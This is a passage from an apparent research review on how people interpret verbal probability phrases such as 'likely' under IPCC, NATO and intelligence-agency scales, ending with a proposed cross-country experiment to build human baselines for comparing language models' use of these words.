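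Some of that variation isn't inconsistency, because a person can correctly call both a 60% and an 80% chance "likely", so a survey should test consistency by repeating exactly the same item. Researchers should run the same check on models. When Petridis and colleagues had Mistral-7B turn numbers into phrases and back again, the final numbers matched the originals no better than chance. Such a model has no stable interpretation of the phrases to compare with a human baseline.

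### Do readers follow official definitions?

US intelligence agencies and the IPCC tell their writers which phrase to use for each range of probabilities, as Kent had hoped to do. If everyone followed one scale, "likely" would have a correct range, and researchers could test a model against it without a survey.

Readers mostly don't follow these scales. British and Australian readers who could look up the IPCC's definitions gave numbers that matched them about a quarter of the time. Random numbers would match about 22% of the time, because the four ranges average 22 points wide. In an earlier study of the IPCC's phrases, people clicked on the link to the definitions about one time in eight.

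Mandel and Irwin made the definitions harder to miss by showing people NATO's five-phrase scale just before the forecast and letting them look at it again before answering. NATO defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%, yet only 40% of best estimates fell within the right range when the forecast contained just the word. The median answer for each word was close to 50%. People who saw the scale without its numbers gave similar best estimates, so the definitions had little effect on those estimates.

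Organisations also disagree about the definitions. Ho and colleagues compared the US intelligence scale with one from Britain's Defence Intelligence and found that every phrase had a different range. "Unlikely", for example, was 20–45% in the American scale and 15–20% in the British one. British analysts' own interpretations of most phrases fitted the American scale better than the British one.

### A dictionary built from survey answers

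Ho and colleagues proposed setting the official ranges to match how people already understand the words. They used American respondents' lowest, best and highest estimates for four phrases presented on their own. One method used only the best estimates and put the boundary between two phrases at the point where people became more likely to give a number for the second phrase than for the first. The other method turned each person's three estimates into a triangular membership function, averaged the functions for each phrase, and assigned every probability to the phrase that fitted it best.

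| Phrase | IPCC | From best estimates | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" | Below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| "Unlikely" | Below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| "Likely" | Above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| "Very likely" | Above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |

In the article's table, between 41% and 50% of the British and Australian answers to the IPCC's sentences fell inside the new ranges, depending on the country and method. (The article's text gives slightly lower averages of 40% and 43%.) Wider ranges explain little of the improvement over the IPCC's scale, because random answers would fall inside the new ranges 25% of the time, compared with 22% for the old ones.

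The new dictionary would let a writer call a 42% chance "likely", although nearly everyone in other surveys puts the word above 50%, because its four phrases have to cover the whole scale and none of them refers to the middle. In a dictionary that Ho and colleagues built from the Canadian analysts' ratings, which included "even chance", the membership functions put "likely" at 50–80%. Ho and colleagues accept that no dictionary is universal and recommend making a separate one for each field. The ranges show how best to divide the scale among a particular set of words, so they are a poor baseline for a model that can use any words.

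The analysts' dictionary seemed to do much better than the official ones. In the test with British analysts, 79% of answers fell within its ranges when it was built from membership functions, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British one. But the two official averages appear to include "realistic possibility", a phrase for which almost no answers fell in range and which the new dictionary omits. Without it, the official averages would be about 60% and 64%, judging by the supplement by Ho and colleagues.

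The answer format probably explains much of the remaining gap with the American scale. That scale defines "remote chance" as 1–5% and "almost certainly" as 95–99%, and it scored 0% on the first and 12% on the second. The Canadian analysts had rated probabilities in steps of ten, and the British did a similar task. Neither range contains a multiple of ten, so hardly any answer could match. When Ho and colleagues left out these two phrases, the American scale scored 81% and the survey-based one 79%.

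### Numbers beside the words

Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers follow a scale more closely if it is easier to see. Each participant saw the intelligence statements in one of four formats, chosen at random.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
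| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the part shared by a person's range and the official one, divided by the total span the two cover. If the official range is 5–20% and a person answers 1–15%, the two share 10 points of a 19-point span, so the overlap is 53%. This measure penalizes precise answers. Someone who answers 45–55% when the official range is 40–60% scores only 50%, although their whole range is inside the official one. The 66% therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of readers understood the phrases as intended.

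The link and the pointer had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the people offered them used them. Those who opened the full scale did so for an average of only two of the eight statements. But even among people who used these aids at least once, the overlap was only 44% with the link and 49% with the pointer.

In the study of IPCC sentences in 17 languages, printing the range after the phrase also raised the share of answers that matched the official meanings, from 27% to 40% on average. Budescu reports that agreement improved in every sample.

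Forecasts may not need the words. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, 69% of best estimates fell within the right range whether the forecast gave both the word and the numbers or only the numbers. The other 31% fell outside the range, even though it was 30 points wide and shown on the screen. Those participants may have answered carelessly or given their own opinion about the civilians. If as many people do this when they see only a word, it would account for about half of the 60% who missed the range in that format. Some of what surveys record as disagreement about a word therefore probably has other causes.

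A common objection is that numbers suggest more precision than the forecaster has. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) consider this a particular risk when a machine gives the number, and add that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread it. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose director, Alan Barnes, introduced phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". His analysts resisted for similar reasons but got used to the phrases during the eight-year trial, and Barnes reported that people paid more attention to the judgements as a result.

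A range can mislead readers in a different way from a single number. Suppose a forecaster who is confident that the chance is about 62% writes "likely (60–90%)". The range only defines the word "likely", but a reader may think it shows how unsure the forecaster is and settle on the midpoint, 75%. Budescu recommends letting writers narrow the range when their evidence allows, for instance to "likely (65–75%)".

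Numbers don't remove the effects of context either. Windschitl and Weber found that a forecast of "70%" seems more or less certain to people depending on the event it describes. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, used forecasts about a share price and found that words were better at conveying the adviser's implied recommendation, while numbers were better at conveying the probability. They suggest giving forecasts in numbers and stating any advice separately.

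Printing a numeric range beside a probability word can help a model's users, but it doesn't help researchers build a baseline. People who read "likely (60–90%)" and answer 75% may just be giving the middle of the range, so their answer doesn't show how they understand "likely".

### The missing experiment

Wintle and colleagues point out that basing a scale on readers' survey answers assumes that people know how they themselves use the words. Testing this requires the same people to use the phrases and then say what they meant by them.

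Most of the methods already exist. Wallsten and Budescu describe two studies that mainly tested whether people's judgements were more accurate in words or in numbers. Participants made the two kinds of judgement in separate sessions and also drew membership functions for the phrases they had chosen. In another experiment, people bid on lotteries whose chances other participants had described, and their bids were generally consistent with how they understood the phrases.

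A new experiment could combine these methods. In each of five countries, 300 people could forecast 40 events, such as football results and rainfall, in their own words. A week later, they would give percentages for the same events in a new order. Half of them would give the percentages first, in case one session influences the other. If a person gives an average of 75% to the events they called "likely", then 75% is what they mean by the word in practice. Some items should be pictures of marbles in a vase, because news during the week could change a person's forecast about a football team but not about the marbles.

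Random error could create a false difference between how people use a phrase and what they say it means. People will tend to write "almost certain" when they happen to feel unusually sure, and the numbers they give a week later will be less extreme. If a person's numbers average 50% and have a repeat correlation of 0.8, an event that felt like 90% in the first session will get about 50 + 0.8 × (90 − 50) = 82% in the second. "Almost certain" would then seem to mean a lower probability in use than people say it does, even if they describe their use perfectly. Asking for the numbers twice would let researchers measure this effect and correct for it.

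New participants then read the phrases and choose between two bets with the same prize, one on the event and one on a spinner with a known chance of winning. Someone who prefers the event to a 60% spinner, but prefers a 70% spinner to the event, is acting as if the event's chance were between 60% and 70%. Some readers are told what the event is and others see only the phrase, so comparing the two groups shows how much readers rely on their own knowledge. Readers could also earn money by correctly guessing the forecaster's number. A reader who guesses 75% but bets as if the chance were 60% has probably understood the word but doubted the forecaster.

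Finally, everyone does a translation task, with the phrases presented both alone and in sentences, and repeats it a week later. The models also do every task.

The countries could include the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, where people would answer in English, and China, where they would answer in Chinese. The Chinese participants would describe the same vases in their own words. Researchers could then pair the Chinese and English phrases that people use for the same number of marbles, instead of relying on a translation such as *kěnéng* for "likely".

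Suppose an existing survey puts "likely" at 70% and a model puts it at 80%. The experiment could help explain the gap.

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| People answer 80% when they get exactly the same question as the model | The earlier survey asked a different question |
| People answer 70%, but the events they call "likely" average 80% in their own numbers | People misreport their use, and the model has learned how they really use the word |
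| People answer 70% in one country and 80% in another, whatever the task | The baseline came from the wrong population |
| People's figures are near 70% in every task and country, and the model's are near 80% | The model understands the word differently |
| The model answers 80%, but the events it calls "likely" average 70% in its own numbers | The model misreports its own use |

The samples would be large enough to detect gaps of this size. If the difference between use and report has a standard deviation of 15 points across individuals, the average for 300 people has a standard error of 0.9 points, and a comparison between two countries has a standard error of 1.2 points. Several explanations could each account for part of the gap, and the results could differ from phrase to phrase.

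Writers and readers might also attach different numbers to the same word. Earlier studies found that readers usually take a forecast to be closer to 50% than the forecaster meant. If people write "likely" when they mean 75% but readers take it to mean 65%, a model would need both figures. It should interpret a user's "likely" as 75%, but use the word for a 65% chance in its reply.
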